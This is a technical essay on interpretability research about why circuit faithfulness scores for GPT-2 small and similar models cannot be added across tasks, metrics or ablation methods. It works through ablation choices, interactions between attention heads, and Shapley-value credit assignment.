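They turned the comparison into a statistical test. To build each random circuit, they combined random paths from the model's input to its output until they had enough edges. They made 100 such circuits and measured how far each one's task score was from the full model's. The null hypothesis was that the published circuit is more faithful than at most 90% of random circuits. To reject it at the 5% significance level they chose, the published circuit has to be more faithful than at least 96 of the 100.

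The test becomes harder as the random circuits grow, but GPT-2 small's IOI and greater-than circuits were significantly more faithful than even random circuits containing 90% of the model's edges. Hsu and colleagues repeated the test with their own circuits, using a threshold of 80% and only ten random draws. Their circuits passed the test against random circuits of up to about 60% of the model's size.

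This is good evidence that the published circuits' performance is not due to chance, but weaker evidence that they behave like the full model. A random circuit that lacks a tenth of all edges will probably lack some that the task depends on, so even a very large one can fail badly. Shi and colleagues also ran a stricter test of whether circuit and model are equally likely to outperform each other on a given prompt, and both circuits failed it. The IOI circuit did better than the full model on 24% of prompts and the greater-than circuit on 7%, while an equivalent circuit would do so on about half.

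A ranking against random circuits also doesn't separate good circuits from mediocre ones when they all rank above the random ones. In *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, each of the 75 circuits ranks above all 100 random edge sets of the same size.

We could instead replace b′ with the average score of random circuits. The effect would depend on the task. On exam questions, Wu and Barez found that random circuits scored around 0.1 to 0.2 on their bounded measure, because even a poor circuit sometimes scores close to the model by chance. Their own circuits, with 1.3% of the model's edges, reached about 0.6. Counting the random score as zero would lower that to between 0.50 and 0.56.

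### An 85% circuit from 2026

Recent work still follows the conventions of *Have Faith in Faithfulness*. *Where Animacy Lives in Large Language Models* (Punzo, Cinà and Pezzelle, 2026) studies whether a model predicts that a sentence will continue with a person or a thing. The expected continuation is a person after "The victim was examined by the" and a thing after "The victim was blinded by the". The metric is the average logit of about 450 nouns for people minus that of about 450 nouns for things.

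They kept a pair of prompts only if the model favoured people on the clean prompt and things on the corrupted one, which GPT-2 small did on 4,721 of 9,532 pairs. Every corrupted prompt in the evaluation therefore reverses the preference, so a circuit that left the model neutral would score above zero on every pair.

Punzo and colleagues then computed normalised faithfulness for each pair, averaged the scores, and accepted the smallest circuit that reached 85%. For GPT-2 small this circuit scored 86.2%, which was 87.6 percentage points higher than random edges scored. Random edges scored about −1%, so using them as the zero point would hardly change the result.

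The reversal matters more. If a model preferred people on a clean prompt exactly as strongly as it preferred things on the corrupted one, a score of 86.2% would mean that the circuit keeps 72% of the clean preference. An IOI circuit with the same score, measured against the corrupted inputs described above, would keep 86%.

### A common range without a common unit

Hanna and colleagues introduced the normalised score to compare results across tasks. One could argue that it also allows scores to be added, since every task then runs from 0 for an empty circuit to 1 for the full model, and the differences between metrics seem to disappear.

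The scale works well for comparing circuits on a single task. The baseline b′ cannot change which of two circuits scores higher, because a higher m always means a higher score as long as b is greater than b′. It also cannot change the ratio of their shortfalls from 1, because both shortfalls have the same denominator. So when Hanna and colleagues compare methods for finding circuits on one task, their ranking does not depend on where zero is.

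The baseline can reverse the ranking of circuits from different tasks. A gender-bias circuit that keeps 30% of the model's preference has a faithfulness score of 85%, while an IOI circuit that keeps 80% of the model's preference scores 80%.

The size of a percentage point also differs between tasks, because it is a hundredth of each task's gap. It is 0.038 logits for IOI, 0.128 logits for capital and country, and 0.0032 in probability for subject–verb agreement. Other papers use different quantities in the formula. *Failure by Interference* (2025), which studies how models close brackets, uses a value calculated for the correct token alone. On its simplest task, a circuit of one attention head and all the MLP layers in GPT-2 small scores 0.96.

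Adding two normalised scores therefore adds fractions of different gaps. A score of 85% represents 10.9 of 12.8 logits for capital and country, but 0.27 of a probability difference of 0.32 for subject–verb agreement. Their sum, 170%, is not a fraction of either gap, and the formula doesn't define a combined gap that includes both.

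## What remains in the model after zero, mean or resample ablation?

Mean and resample ablation remove only the part of a component's output that varies between the prompts in the reference distribution. Whatever is the same on all of those prompts stays in the model, so the circuit doesn't have to supply it. Zero ablation removes this constant part too, but it can also disturb later components, which don't normally receive a zero. The choice of ablation therefore changes how much the same circuit has to supply, which changes its score.

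### One head under three ablations

Head 9.9 (layer 9, head 9) is one of the three name mover heads in the IOI circuit. At the end of "While Mary and John were working at the store, John gave a drink to", it attends mainly to "Mary" and adds a vector to the residual stream that raises the logit of "Mary". We can split its output on a prompt x into two parts:

a(x) = μ + v(x).

Here μ is the head's average output over the reference distribution, and v(x) is the deviation from that average on this prompt. Roughly, μ favours names in general and v(x) favours "Mary".

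- For zero ablation, we run the model on the Mary prompt, replace the head's output with a vector of zeros, and let the later layers continue from there. Both parts are gone.
- For mean ablation, we first run the model on many three-name prompts from the same template, such as "While Alice and Tom were working at the store, Ruth gave a drink to". We average the head's output at the last token to get μ, then insert μ into the run on the Mary prompt.
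- For resample ablation, we run the model on just one three-name prompt, x′, and insert the head's output from that run, μ + v(x′). If the head copied "Alice" there, the later layers now receive a signal for "Alice".

| Ablation | Head's output | Signal that a name is due | Signal for a particular name |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | μ + v(x) | Present | Mary |
| Zero | 0 | Absent | None |
| Mean | μ | Present | None |
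| Resample | μ + v(x′) | Present | Alice |

Wang and colleagues chose mean ablation partly to remove the identity of the name while keeping the information that the head is outputting a name. The ablated heads' average outputs still supply their share of that information, so the circuit does not need to include whatever mechanism determines that the sentence should continue with a name rather than "the" or "her".

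Whether this raises the score depends on the metric. A signal that favours all names equally cancels out of the logit difference, but a circuit can score better under the KL divergence because the frozen averages help put probability on names.

The reference distribution determines what information μ contains. Ordinary IOI prompts always repeat one name. If Wang and colleagues had averaged over those prompts, μ would still have contained the information that a name was repeated, and the ablated heads would have kept supplying it. Detecting the repeated name is a large part of the task, so they averaged over prompts with three different names instead. They also averaged within each template, because the word at a given position may be a verb in one template and a conjunction in another. Averaging across templates would have blurred the grammatical information they meant to keep.

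The number of prompts in the average also matters. An average over a single prompt is resample ablation, and an average over a handful still contains some information about the particular names in them. Miller and colleagues found that the IOI circuit's score rises steadily as the average includes more prompts. They report that the original study used about seven per template.

### Values that the model never produces

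Zero ablation leaves none of a component's output behind, but zero has no special meaning inside the model. Wang and colleagues call it an arbitrary value, and point out that later components may rely on a head's average output as a fixed offset.

Suppose a head's contribution along one direction of the residual stream is always between 4 and 6, depending on the prompt, and a later MLP layer works normally only if it receives more than 3. Mean ablation sets the contribution to about 5 and resample ablation sets it to between 4 and 6, so the layer still receives enough. Zero ablation sets it to 0, which never happens in normal use, and the layer fails on every prompt. The model then does badly even if the head's information was irrelevant to the task.

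Mean and resample ablation reduce this problem but don't remove it. If a head's contribution is always either 4 or 6, mean ablation replaces it with 5, which the head also never produces. Resample ablation uses a value that occurs on some prompt, but that value may conflict with what the other components supply on the current prompt. Li and Janson (2024), in *Optimal ablation for interpretability*, note that the values inside a model depend on one another so closely that almost any replacement creates a combination that no input would produce.

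### The IOI circuit under other ablations

Miller and colleagues took the published IOI circuit and changed one feature of the faithfulness test after another. They started from the original procedure, mean ablation of whole heads at specific token positions, with which Wang and colleagues had measured 87% faithfulness.

| Change to the test | Effect on the IOI circuit's score |
|---|---|
| Ablate edges instead of whole heads | Substantially higher |
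| Use resample instead of mean ablation | Lower, though with edges the difference is not statistically significant |
| Treat all token positions alike | Consistently lower |
| Average over more three-name prompts | Higher |

The most awkward result is a median score well over 100%, which comes from ablating edges at specific token positions. Wang and colleagues describe their circuit as connections between heads at particular tokens, so this test best matches their hypothesis. It suggests that the circuit typically exaggerates the model's preference, whereas the original test's score of 87% suggests that the circuit falls 13% short of the model. Part of the difference comes from the order of averaging, since this median is taken over scores for individual prompts, but Miller and colleagues used the same kind of score for all the variants they compared.

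Edge ablation gives a higher score than node ablation for the IOI circuit, but it gave lower scores in another study. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compares the two tests on a copying task in Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion parameters. Keeping all the outgoing connections of a circuit's components, instead of only the selected edges, raised accuracy by up to 85 percentage points. The metrics may explain some of this disagreement. Cutting useful connections can only lower accuracy, but a logit difference can rise when a test cuts connections that worked against the right answer.

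Miller and colleagues found similar sensitivity in two circuits from other models. One completes the documentation of Python functions in a small attention-only model. Its discoverers had resampled whole heads. When Miller and colleagues ablated edges instead, the circuit did much better under mean ablation than under resample ablation, so its discoverers could have been more or less confident in the same circuit depending on which test they chose.

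The second circuit recalls which of three sports an athlete plays, in a Pythia model with 2.8 billion parameters. When Miller and colleagues applied mean ablation to the whole model, it chose the right sport about a third of the time, as often as guessing would. When they applied resample ablation, it was never right, because the replacement activations always came from a player of another sport and so carried wrong information rather than none. The circuit also scored 0% under resample ablation. The original work aimed to find where the model recalls the fact and did not claim a complete circuit, so this score does not refute it.

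### A compiled model with two correct circuits

Scores in GPT-2 small might vary because nobody has found the right circuit yet. To rule this out, Miller and colleagues turned to models whose algorithm is known. These models come from Tracr, which compiles a short program into the weights of a small transformer without any training.

One of these models, X-Proportion, outputs at each position the proportion of characters so far that are "x". For the input y, x, z, x, w, the right output is 0, 1/2, 1/3, 1/2, 2/5. The model has two layers with one attention head each, but it doesn't use the first layer's head or the second layer's MLP. That leaves the input, the first layer's MLP, the second layer's head and the output.

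The disputed part is the edge that runs directly from the input to the head. The head uses only the position of each token from this edge, and those positions are the same for every input.

1. Under resample ablation, the edge carries activations from another input, such as z, w, w, y, x. The characters are different but the positions are identical, so the head works as before. The edge does not need to be in the circuit.
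2. Under zero ablation, the edge carries nothing. The head loses the positions that it needs, and the output is wrong. The edge has to be in the circuit.

Each circuit is correct for its own ablation. Which one we want depends on whether working out the positions is part of the task, and we cannot tell that from the prompts alone.

The ambiguity had already led to a flawed evaluation. When Conmy and colleagues tested three search algorithms on this model, they treated the zero-ablation circuit as the correct answer, although all three algorithms used resample ablation or approximated it. None fully recovered that circuit. Miller and colleagues adapted two of the algorithms so that all three worked on edges, then compared the results with the resample-ablation circuit. All three recovered it perfectly.

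The example also matters for any attempt to measure how much of a model its circuits cover. The number of edges in the explanation depends on the ablation, even though the model, the prompts and the behaviour are fixed and fully understood.

### Missing information and misleading information

Li and Janson separate two ways in which an ablation can damage a model. Deletion is the loss of information that the component supplied about the current input. Spoofing is damage from the replacement value itself, which can make the model treat the input as a different one or conflict with information from other components. A measure of a component's importance should reflect only deletion.

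Ablation can remove a component's information or replace it with wrong information. Suppose a model has two possible inputs and two labels, and relies entirely on one component to tell the inputs apart. If that component's information disappears, the model can do no better than give each label a probability of 0.5. If the component instead carries the value for the other input, the model confidently chooses the wrong label. If the intact model gives the right label a probability of 0.99, the KL divergence from the intact model is about 0.64 in the first case and 4.5 in the second. Resample ablation that picks one of the two inputs at random would average about 2.25, more than three times the divergence from missing information alone.

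Li and Janson's remedy is optimal ablation, which replaces the component's output with a constant, a\*, chosen to keep the ablated model's predictions as close as possible to the full model's on average over the task's prompts. They start from the mean and adjust it by gradient descent. Because a\* is the same for every prompt, it carries no information about the current one.

No replacement that is independent of the prompt can do less damage than optimal ablation. Any such replacement is either a constant or a random choice among constants, and the average loss over several constants cannot be lower than the loss of the best one. Li and Janson conclude that any damage zero, mean or resample ablation does beyond that of optimal ablation is due to spoofing.

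They measured this excess by ablating each of GPT-2 small's 144 heads and 12 MLP layers in turn on IOI prompts. The loss is the KL divergence from the full model. The table also includes counterfactual ablation, a form of resample ablation that takes the replacement from a copy of the same prompt with three random names. The ordinary resampling in this experiment draws on any other IOI prompt.

| Ablation | Average loss | Optimal-ablation loss as a share of this loss, median component | Rank correlation with counterfactual ablation |
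|---|---|---|---|
| Zero | 0.0584 | 11.1% | 0.590 |
| Mean | 0.0405 | 33.0% | 0.825 |
| Resample | 0.0559 | 17.7% | 0.828 |
| Counterfactual | 0.0296 | 88.9% | 1 |
| Optimal | 0.0035 | 100% | 0.907 |

For the median component, spoofing accounts for 89% of the damage from zero ablation, 67% from mean ablation and 82% from ordinary resampling. The last column shows that the methods also rank the components' importance differently, and that the ranking from zero ablation differs most from the counterfactual one.

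These shares do not apply directly to published circuit scores, because Li and Janson ablated one component at a time rather than everything outside a circuit at once. They also averaged by token position across all templates, whereas Wang and colleagues averaged within each template. The counterfactual result suggests that using a closely matched prompt avoids most of the spoofing for a typical component. But the average loss from counterfactual ablation is still more than eight times that from optimal ablation, so it must do much more damage when applied to some other components.

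Published circuits that researchers found by hand look close to the best available under optimal ablation, but far from it under other ablation methods. Li and Janson searched for the best possible circuits for IOI and greater-than. Under optimal ablation, the best circuit of the same size as the hand-found one had a loss 29% lower for IOI and 42% lower for greater-than. Under the other methods they tried, even circuits smaller than the hand-found ones had losses 84–85% lower for IOI and 70–84% lower for greater-than.

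Li and Janson take this as evidence for their method, since the circuits found by hand are based on a detailed study of the mechanism. This is reasonable, but optimal ablation also helps the circuit more than the other methods do. Its constants are fitted to the task, so they can supply any information that helps on all of the task's prompts, including that the next token should be a name. A low loss shows that the excluded components' information about individual prompts wasn't needed, but not that the circuit explains what the constants supply.

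### What the IOI and greater-than scores take for granted

The tests of the two best-known circuits in GPT-2 small also ablate different parts of the model. The IOI test ablated none of the 12 MLP layers, because Wang and colleagues reasoned that the task depends on moving information between tokens, which only attention heads can do.

The MLP layers are nevertheless essential. When Wang and colleagues ablated all of them except the first, the logit difference fell from 3.56 to −1.1, so the model preferred the wrong name. Ablating only the first had a similar effect. Ablating any one of the others made little difference, which may mean they can substitute for one another.

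Hanna and colleagues, in contrast, built the greater-than circuit around MLP layers 8 to 11, and their study's main achievement is explaining how these layers favour later years. During the test, the direct connections from the other eight MLP layers to these four carry activations from the prompt whose start year ends in 01. Unlike the IOI score, the greater-than score therefore depends on a claim about which MLP layers matter and how they are connected.

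In the greater-than test, the circuit begins at its seven attention heads, which receive their normal input from the real prompt. It therefore does not explain how the earlier layers prepare the start year for these heads, although Hanna and colleagues also describe a longer version that begins at the input tokens. The 01 prompt differs from the real one only in the last two digits of the start year, so the ablated connections still carry the noun, the century and the fact that a two-digit number is due.

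| | IOI | Greater-than |
|---|---|---|
| Keeps running normally | All 12 MLP layers | The earlier layers' processing, as input to the circuit's heads |
| Survives in the replacement activations | The template's grammar; the fact that a name is due | The noun and century; the fact that a two-digit number is due |
| The circuit must supply | Which of the two names is the right one | The last two digits of the start year and the comparison with them |

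Adding the scores would treat MLP layers 8 to 11 inconsistently. They are part of the explained circuit in the greater-than score, but in the IOI score they are unexplained components that the circuit can still use. Subtracting the overlap would not help, because the IOI study does not estimate how much these four layers contribute to its 87%.

A second problem is that some of the model's computation may not appear in any circuit. To predict the right name or year, GPT-2 small must first determine that a name or a number comes next. Both tests leave this information in place, so neither circuit has to account for it. Adding a hundred more circuits, each with its own closely matched reference prompts, would increase the sum without explaining how the model determines what kind of word comes next.

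### Could a conversion factor fix this?

If each ablation raised or lowered scores by a fixed proportion, we could convert them all to a common scale before adding them. Any other conversion formula would also work, as long as a higher score under one ablation always became a higher score under the other.

An increasing function can convert scores under one ablation into scores under another only if both ablations rank the circuits in the same order. This fails if circuit A scores higher than circuit B under mean ablation but lower under zero ablation. Correcting each circuit's score individually would require measuring how that circuit responds to the new ablation, which is the test the formula was supposed to replace.

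Geng, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Are We Recovering Mechanisms?*, show that the order does change. They took published circuits, including three from GPT-2 small, and made versions of each by swapping anywhere from one part to three quarters of its parts for the same number from outside the circuit. They then scored all the versions by KL divergence under resample, mean and zero ablation.

To check the faithfulness scores, they also measured how often each version of a circuit gave the same answer as the intact model on a separate set of prompts. For the greater-than task, they measured how often it gave a year later than the start year. The table shows the percentage of pairs of altered circuits in which the circuit with the better faithfulness score did worse on this second measure.

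| Task | Resample | Mean | Zero |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 6.1% | 24.7% | 19.5% |
| Greater-than | 4.4% | 6.2% | 53.4% |
| Acronyms | 7.8% | 20.2% | 33.8% |

The second measure stays the same across each row, so a difference within a row means that the ablations ranked some pairs of circuits differently. For greater-than, resample ablation gives the worse circuit the higher score in 4.4% of pairs and zero ablation does so in 53.4%, so the two ablations rank at least 49% of pairs differently. For IOI, the same subtraction shows that resample and mean ablation rank at least 18.6% of pairs differently.

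The effect also differs between tasks. In IOI pairs that included the published circuit, mean ablation favoured the worse circuit 33.9% of the time and zero ablation only 3.9%. In the equivalent greater-than pairs, the figures were 1.7% for mean ablation and 55.6% for zero ablation. A rough rule such as "zero ablation is less reliable" would therefore fail for IOI.

Some of these pairs are not close. In the greater-than pairs where zero ablation favoured the worse of two altered circuits, that circuit did worse by an average of 25.5 percentage points on the second measure.

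The second measure itself uses resample ablation, which probably makes resample ablation look better than it would against a neutral standard. The table is therefore poor evidence that resample ablation is the best method. But the argument against conversion only requires that the orders differ, whichever is right.

Geng and colleagues also tested why the order changes. They propose that the components inside a circuit still react to the replacement values from outside it, and that different circuits react differently. They call this context distortion. They selected 100 pairs of circuits in which the worse circuit scored better, then restored some of the intact model's signals on the ablated connections without changing either circuit. This corrected the order in 96 pairs, and the correction held on new prompts. In 60 pairs, restoring about 5% of the candidate groups of connections was enough.

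The 96 successes show that the replacement values can decide which circuit wins, but not that a typical restoration works, because the search could try up to 50 restorations per case. With resample ablation, restoration worked in 49 of 50 cases, so using activations from real prompts doesn't reliably prevent the problem.

### The case for using different ablations

Miller and colleagues argue that the ablation is part of the definition of the task, so one can object that none of the above is a defect. A researcher who wants the IOI circuit to include the mechanism that makes the model output a name should use zero ablation. A researcher who takes it as given that the model will output a name, and wants to know how it picks which one, should use mean ablation. Optimal ablation measures how well the model could do without a component's information about the prompt.

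This is a good defence of the individual scores. It also means that researchers need not agree on a single correct ablation, as long as they state which one they used and test a circuit in the form they describe, using edges if it consists of edges. But the defence does not justify summing the scores. If the ablation helps to define the task, then the IOI circuit's scores under zero and mean ablation are results for two different tasks, even though the prompts are the same.

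Some findings hold when the ablation method changes. Li and Subramani found, using zero ablation, that removing one task's circuit harms another task about as much as removing the other task's own circuit. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation. *Circuit Compositions* (2024), which studies circuits for string operations, reports that zero and mean ablation agreed closely for operations that take two strings, but not for those that take one. A broad conclusion, such as that a circuit is not specific to its task, can hold even if every score shifts by several points, but a sum of the scores includes all of those shifts.

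## Do the scores add up when task, metric and ablation are all the same?

The scores of two separate parts generally don't add up, even with the same task, metric and ablation. They add up only if neither part's effect depends on whether the other is running. That isn't the case in the IOI circuit, where some heads replace others, some are useless without others and some counteract others. Adding is exact only for the contributions that components make directly to the logits, and only under a condition described below.

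### The condition for adding

Once the task, metric and ablation are fixed, the score depends only on which components we keep, so we can write it as a function F. F(A) is the score when we keep the components in A and ablate all the others, and A ∪ B means A and B kept together. If A and B have no component in common, adding their scores is correct when

F(A ∪ B) = F(A) + F(B).

An empty circuit must also score zero (F(∅) = 0), because otherwise the sum would count the baseline twice. Normalised faithfulness meets this requirement by design.

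The interaction is whatever the sum gets wrong:

I(A, B) = F(A ∪ B) − F(A) − F(B).

Here are three invented examples, with scores as percentages of the full model's performance.

| Relationship | A alone | B alone | Sum | Together | Interaction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant: either part is enough | 100% | 100% | 200% | 100% | −100 |
| Dependent: each part needs the other | 0% | 0% | 0% | 100% | +100 |
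| Opposed: B cancels some of A's output | 130% | 0% | 130% | 100% | −30 |

The opposing part scores 0% alone because without A it has nothing to cancel. If it lowered the score by the same amount with or without A, it would score −30% alone, and the sum of 130% and −30% would be correct. Scores can therefore be added even when a part works against the task, as long as its effect doesn't depend on other parts.

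In *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025) built a toy transformer that shows where interactions come from. Two attention heads each output 1, or 0 when ablated, and a later component receives their sum, x.

- In an AND gate, the later component outputs max(x − 1, 0), which is 1 only if both heads are running.
- In an OR gate, it outputs 1 − max(1 − x, 0), which is 1 if at least one head is running.
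- In an ADDER gate, it passes on the sum. The second head outputs 1.5 in this version, so the heads score 40% and 60% alone and 100% together.

The same two heads each score 0% in the AND gate and 100% in the OR gate. The interaction comes from the component that reads their outputs, so we couldn't discover it by studying only the heads.

### Keeping a part or removing it

Researchers also measure a part's importance by removing it from an otherwise intact model. If A and B together make up the whole, the loss from removing A is F(A ∪ B) − F(B). Removing one of two redundant parts costs nothing, so their losses sum to 0%. Removing one of two dependent parts costs everything, so their losses sum to 200%. The errors are the reverse of those we get from keeping one part at a time:

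- The separate scores sum to F(A ∪ B) − I(A, B).
- The removal losses sum to F(A ∪ B) + I(A, B).

Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) explain in *How to use and interpret activation patching* that if researchers search for a circuit by corrupting one component at a time in a clean run, they find both inputs of an AND gate but may miss both inputs of an OR gate. If they instead restore one component at a time in a corrupted run, they find both OR inputs but may miss both AND inputs.

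### Name movers and their backups

The three name mover heads in the IOI circuit copy "Mary" to the output. When Wang and colleagues knocked out all three at once, the logit difference fell by only 5%, because other heads, including the eight backup name movers, took over. The 5% drop therefore understates how much the name mover heads contribute to the intact model's performance.

*Copy Suppression* (McDougall, Conmy et al., 2023) explains part of this compensation. When earlier components predict a word that has already appeared in the text, the negative name mover heads, 10.7 and 11.10, attend to that occurrence and make the model less likely to repeat the word. Without the name movers, the prediction of "Mary" is weaker, so the negative heads suppress it less, which accounts for 39% of the compensation. The name movers' output also normally makes the backup heads attend less to names.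 Without that output, the backup heads attend to names more and copy them.

An appendix to the IOI paper shows how much a head's measured value depends on which other heads are missing. Wang and colleagues ablate everything outside the circuit, then remove the circuit's heads one after another and report the logit difference after each removal. The intact circuit has a logit difference of 2.62 in this list, but the 87% score is based on 3.10, so the list's figures are best compared with one another.

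| Removed so far | Logit difference |
|---|---|
| Nothing | 2.62 |
| Name mover 9.9 | 2.26 |
| Name movers 9.9 and 10.0 | 1.91 |
| All three name movers | 2.11 |
| All three name movers and six backup heads | 0.81 |

Removing the last name mover raised the logit difference by 0.20. The three name movers together account for a loss of 0.51 and the six backup heads for a loss of 1.30, although the backups mostly take on the name movers' role only when the name movers are gone. The loss would probably have been divided very differently if the same nine heads had been removed in another order.

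Compensation also happens outside this circuit. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) found that when they ablated one attention layer of a language model, another layer compensated. They saw this even in models trained without dropout, a method that randomly switches off parts of a network during training. Wang and colleagues had suspected that dropout caused the compensation.

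### Heads that depend on one another

The same appendix shows the effect of removing a whole class of heads. The last column gives the loss as a percentage of the circuit's 2.62.

| Class removed | Logit difference left | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| Four S-inhibition heads | 0.24 | 91% |
| Three duplicate token heads | 0.60 | 77% |
| Four induction heads | 0.97 | 63% |
| Two previous token heads | 1.31 | 50% |

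These losses sum to 281%. All four classes belong to the chain that steers the name movers, so breaking it at any point damages the same final result, and the sum counts much of that damage several times.

The effects of heads within one class can come much closer to adding up. If we start from the circuit without S-inhibition heads and put back one of the four, the logit difference rises by 0.77, 0.68, 0.62 or 0.19, depending on the head. These gains sum to 2.26, and putting back all four produces a gain of 2.38. For the three duplicate token heads, the separate gains sum to 2.81, but putting back all three produces a gain of only 2.02. So we can't tell whether the effects of several heads add just from knowing that the heads do the same job.

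### The negative heads and the smaller circuit

Removing both negative heads, 10.7 and 11.10, raises the circuit's logit difference by 1.45, from 2.62 to 4.07, which is more than the full model's 3.56. Removing only 11.10 raises it by 0.51 and removing only 10.7 raises it by 0.65, a total of just 1.16. McDougall and colleagues' work suggests that the gap arises because 11.10 acts as a backup for 10.7. It suppresses a word less when 10.7 has already suppressed it, and more when 10.7 is missing.

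This helps to explain why the naive circuit of 13 heads, which omits both negative heads, comes within 0.1 of the full model's logit difference, while the published circuit falls short by 0.46. Adding the published circuit's other 13 heads to the naive circuit lowers its logit difference by 0.36 to 0.56, or 10% to 16% of the full model's. In a sum of scores, these heads would have to count as a negative share of what researchers have explained, even though they are part of the mechanism.

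Heimersheim and Nanda consider this an unsolved problem. Someone who finds only half of the helpful components and none of the opposing ones may appear to have matched or exceeded the full model's performance.

### How much do the other 118 heads contribute?

Wang and colleagues' completeness test shows that the 118 heads outside the circuit don't contribute a fixed amount, so a score of 87% doesn't mean that they always contribute the remaining 13%, a logit difference of 0.46.

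The test removes the same set of heads, K, from both the circuit C and the full model M, and compares what is left:

| F(C without K) − F(M without K) |.

The result should be small for every subset K of the circuit. Wang and colleagues motivate this with a model that runs two identical circuits in parallel and needs only one of them. Either circuit is perfectly faithful on its own. But if K is all of one circuit, removing K leaves that circuit empty, while the model still works using the other.

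The test also shows whether scores add. If they did, removing K would subtract F(K) from both the circuit's score and the model's, so their difference would stay at 0.46 whichever K we removed.

A circuit of 26 heads has about 67 million subsets, so Wang and colleagues could try only some of them. They removed random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search, which added one head at a time to make the difference large. The difference was small for random sets and whole classes, but the greedy search found sets with a difference of up to 3.09. One set it found consisted of two name movers, two induction heads and a previous token head.

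The heads outside the circuit make a difference of 0.46 when the circuit is intact and up to 3.09 when certain heads are missing. At least 2.63 of that, or 74% of the full model's logit difference, is interaction. This is an extreme case because the search selected for large differences. The results for random sets suggest that most removals do much less. But the search found similarly large differences for the naive circuit, so the published circuit did no better than the naive one on this hardest version of the test.

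### AND, OR and ADDER gates in GPT-2 small

Chen and colleagues looked for the three kinds of gate among the edges of GPT-2 small on the IOI task. They extracted one circuit by corrupting edges in clean runs and another by restoring edges in corrupted runs. They classified edges found only by corrupting as AND, edges found only by restoring as OR, and edges found by both as ADDER.

They then removed one or two edges leading into the same component and measured the change in KL divergence. For AND edges, removing one did about as much damage as removing two. For OR edges, removing one did very little. For ADDER edges, removing two did much more damage than removing one.

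The gates largely fit the roles that Wang and colleagues had given the heads:

- AND gates usually combine different functions. Induction heads, for example, need input from both duplicate token heads and previous token heads.
- OR gates mostly combine heads with the same function, such as several induction heads that feed one S-inhibition head.
- ADDER gates often combine early and late layers. The final output, for example, adds the contributions of the three name movers.

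In circuits that the ACDC algorithm extracted, the three kinds of edge were about equally common, so roughly two thirds of the edges belonged to gates whose inputs do not simply add. That fraction overstates how much these gates affect the score, because ADDER gates contributed much more to the output than the other two kinds.

The classification is also approximate. If one of the two extracted circuits is much larger than the other, some ADDER edges get the wrong label, so Chen and colleagues used circuits of roughly equal size. KL divergence is a poor test of exact addition because, for small changes, it grows roughly with the square of the change in the logits. Two equal and independent changes can therefore cause about four times the divergence of one.

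### Where adding is exact

The final residual stream is the exact sum of the embedding and every component's output. The unembedding matrix preserves sums, but GPT-2 first applies layer normalisation, which divides the stream by a number S that depends on the stream's overall size. If we hold S at its value from the intact run, the logit difference is

Σ (d · cᵢ) / S, plus a constant,

where cᵢ is the output of component i and d is the direction in the stream that favours "Mary" over "John". Each term is a component's direct contribution. These contributions sum exactly, even if the components responded to one another when they produced their outputs.

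If we ablate a component and let the model recalculate S, the sum is no longer exact. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the change in a logit when only the ablated head's output and the normalisation change:

change = (S/S′ − 1) × original logit + (S/S′) × change in the head's direct contribution.

S′ is the new value of S. Suppose the right word has a logit of 10, of which one head contributes 0.5. If ablating the head removes that contribution and raises S/S′ to 1.02, the logit changes by 0.20 − 0.51 = −0.31 rather than −0.50. The normalisation amplifies everything that remains, which offsets more than a third of the loss.

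Rushing and Nanda studied this in several models, using ordinary text rather than prompts for one task. They estimate that normalisation offsets around 30% of a head's direct contribution on average, but treat this figure as rough because the effect varies greatly between tokens. In Pythia-160M, they examined a head with no later head or MLP layer to compensate for it. On the tokens where that head contributed most, S fell in 91% of cases under resample ablation, 99% under mean ablation and 100% under zero ablation.

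Direct contributions also leave out most of the mechanism. Wang and colleagues found that only a few heads, mainly the three name movers and the two negative heads, have large direct effects on the logits. The S-inhibition heads act through the name movers, so their direct contributions are small, even though the circuit loses 91% of its logit difference without them.

Their indirect effects don't add in the same way, because the components in between are not additive. An attention head multiplies its attention weight on a position by the information it copies from there. Suppose a name mover contributes 0.6 × 5 = 3. Halving either number lowers the contribution by 1.5, so adding the two losses gives 3. But halving both lowers it by only 2.25, to 0.75.

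Indirect effects can still come close to adding in practice. The S-inhibition heads tell the name movers which name is repeated (the token signal, T) and where it first occurred (the position signal, P). Wang and colleagues replaced these heads' outputs with ones from altered prompts and found that the logit difference was approximately

2.31 P + 0.99 T,

where each signal is 1 when it is correct and −1 when it is reversed, and T is 0 for an unrelated name. The average error was 7% of the normal logit difference.

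Results like this support Heimersheim and Nanda's view that most effects of replacing activations add up in logits. The same effects do not add up in probabilities. Suppose two components each add 2 to the log odds of the right answer, starting from even odds. Each alone gives a probability difference of 76%, for a sum of 152%, but together they give only 96%. The greater-than task uses a probability difference, so the parts of its circuit could appear partly redundant even if their effects on the logits were independent.

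### Dividing the total with Shapley values

The Shapley value is a standard way to divide a total among parts that interact. Lloyd Shapley introduced it in 1953 to divide a group's winnings among its members. *Circuit Fingerprints* uses it to divide an attention head's importance among its query, key and value inputs.

To calculate it, we add the parts one at a time and record how much each one changes the score when it joins. We repeat this for every possible order and take the average for each part. With n parts, the Shapley value of part i is

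φᵢ = Σ [ |T|! (n − |T| − 1)! / n! ] · [ F(T ∪ {i}) − F(T) ],

where the sum runs over every set T of the other parts and |T| is the number of parts in T. With only two parts this becomes

φ_A = ½ F(A) + ½ [ F(A ∪ B) − F(B) ],

which is the average of A's score alone and the loss from removing A.

For redundant parts, A adds 100% if it comes first and nothing if it comes second. For dependent parts, A adds nothing if it comes first and 100% if it comes second. A's average contribution over the two orders is 50% in both cases.

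| Relationship | Value of A | Value of B | Score without B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Redundant | 50% | 50% | 100% |
| Dependent | 50% | 50% | 0% |
| Independent, equal halves | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| Opposed | 115% | −15% | 130% |

Shapley values always sum to F(all parts) − F(∅), so the total can never be 200%. Interchangeable parts get equal values, and a part that never changes the score gets zero. These properties make Shapley values a fair way to divide credit.

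But the credits don't show whether the interaction between the parts was positive, negative or absent, because the method gives each part half of it. Parts A and B get 50% each whether they are redundant, dependent or independent, even though the model without B scores 100%, 0% or 50% respectively.

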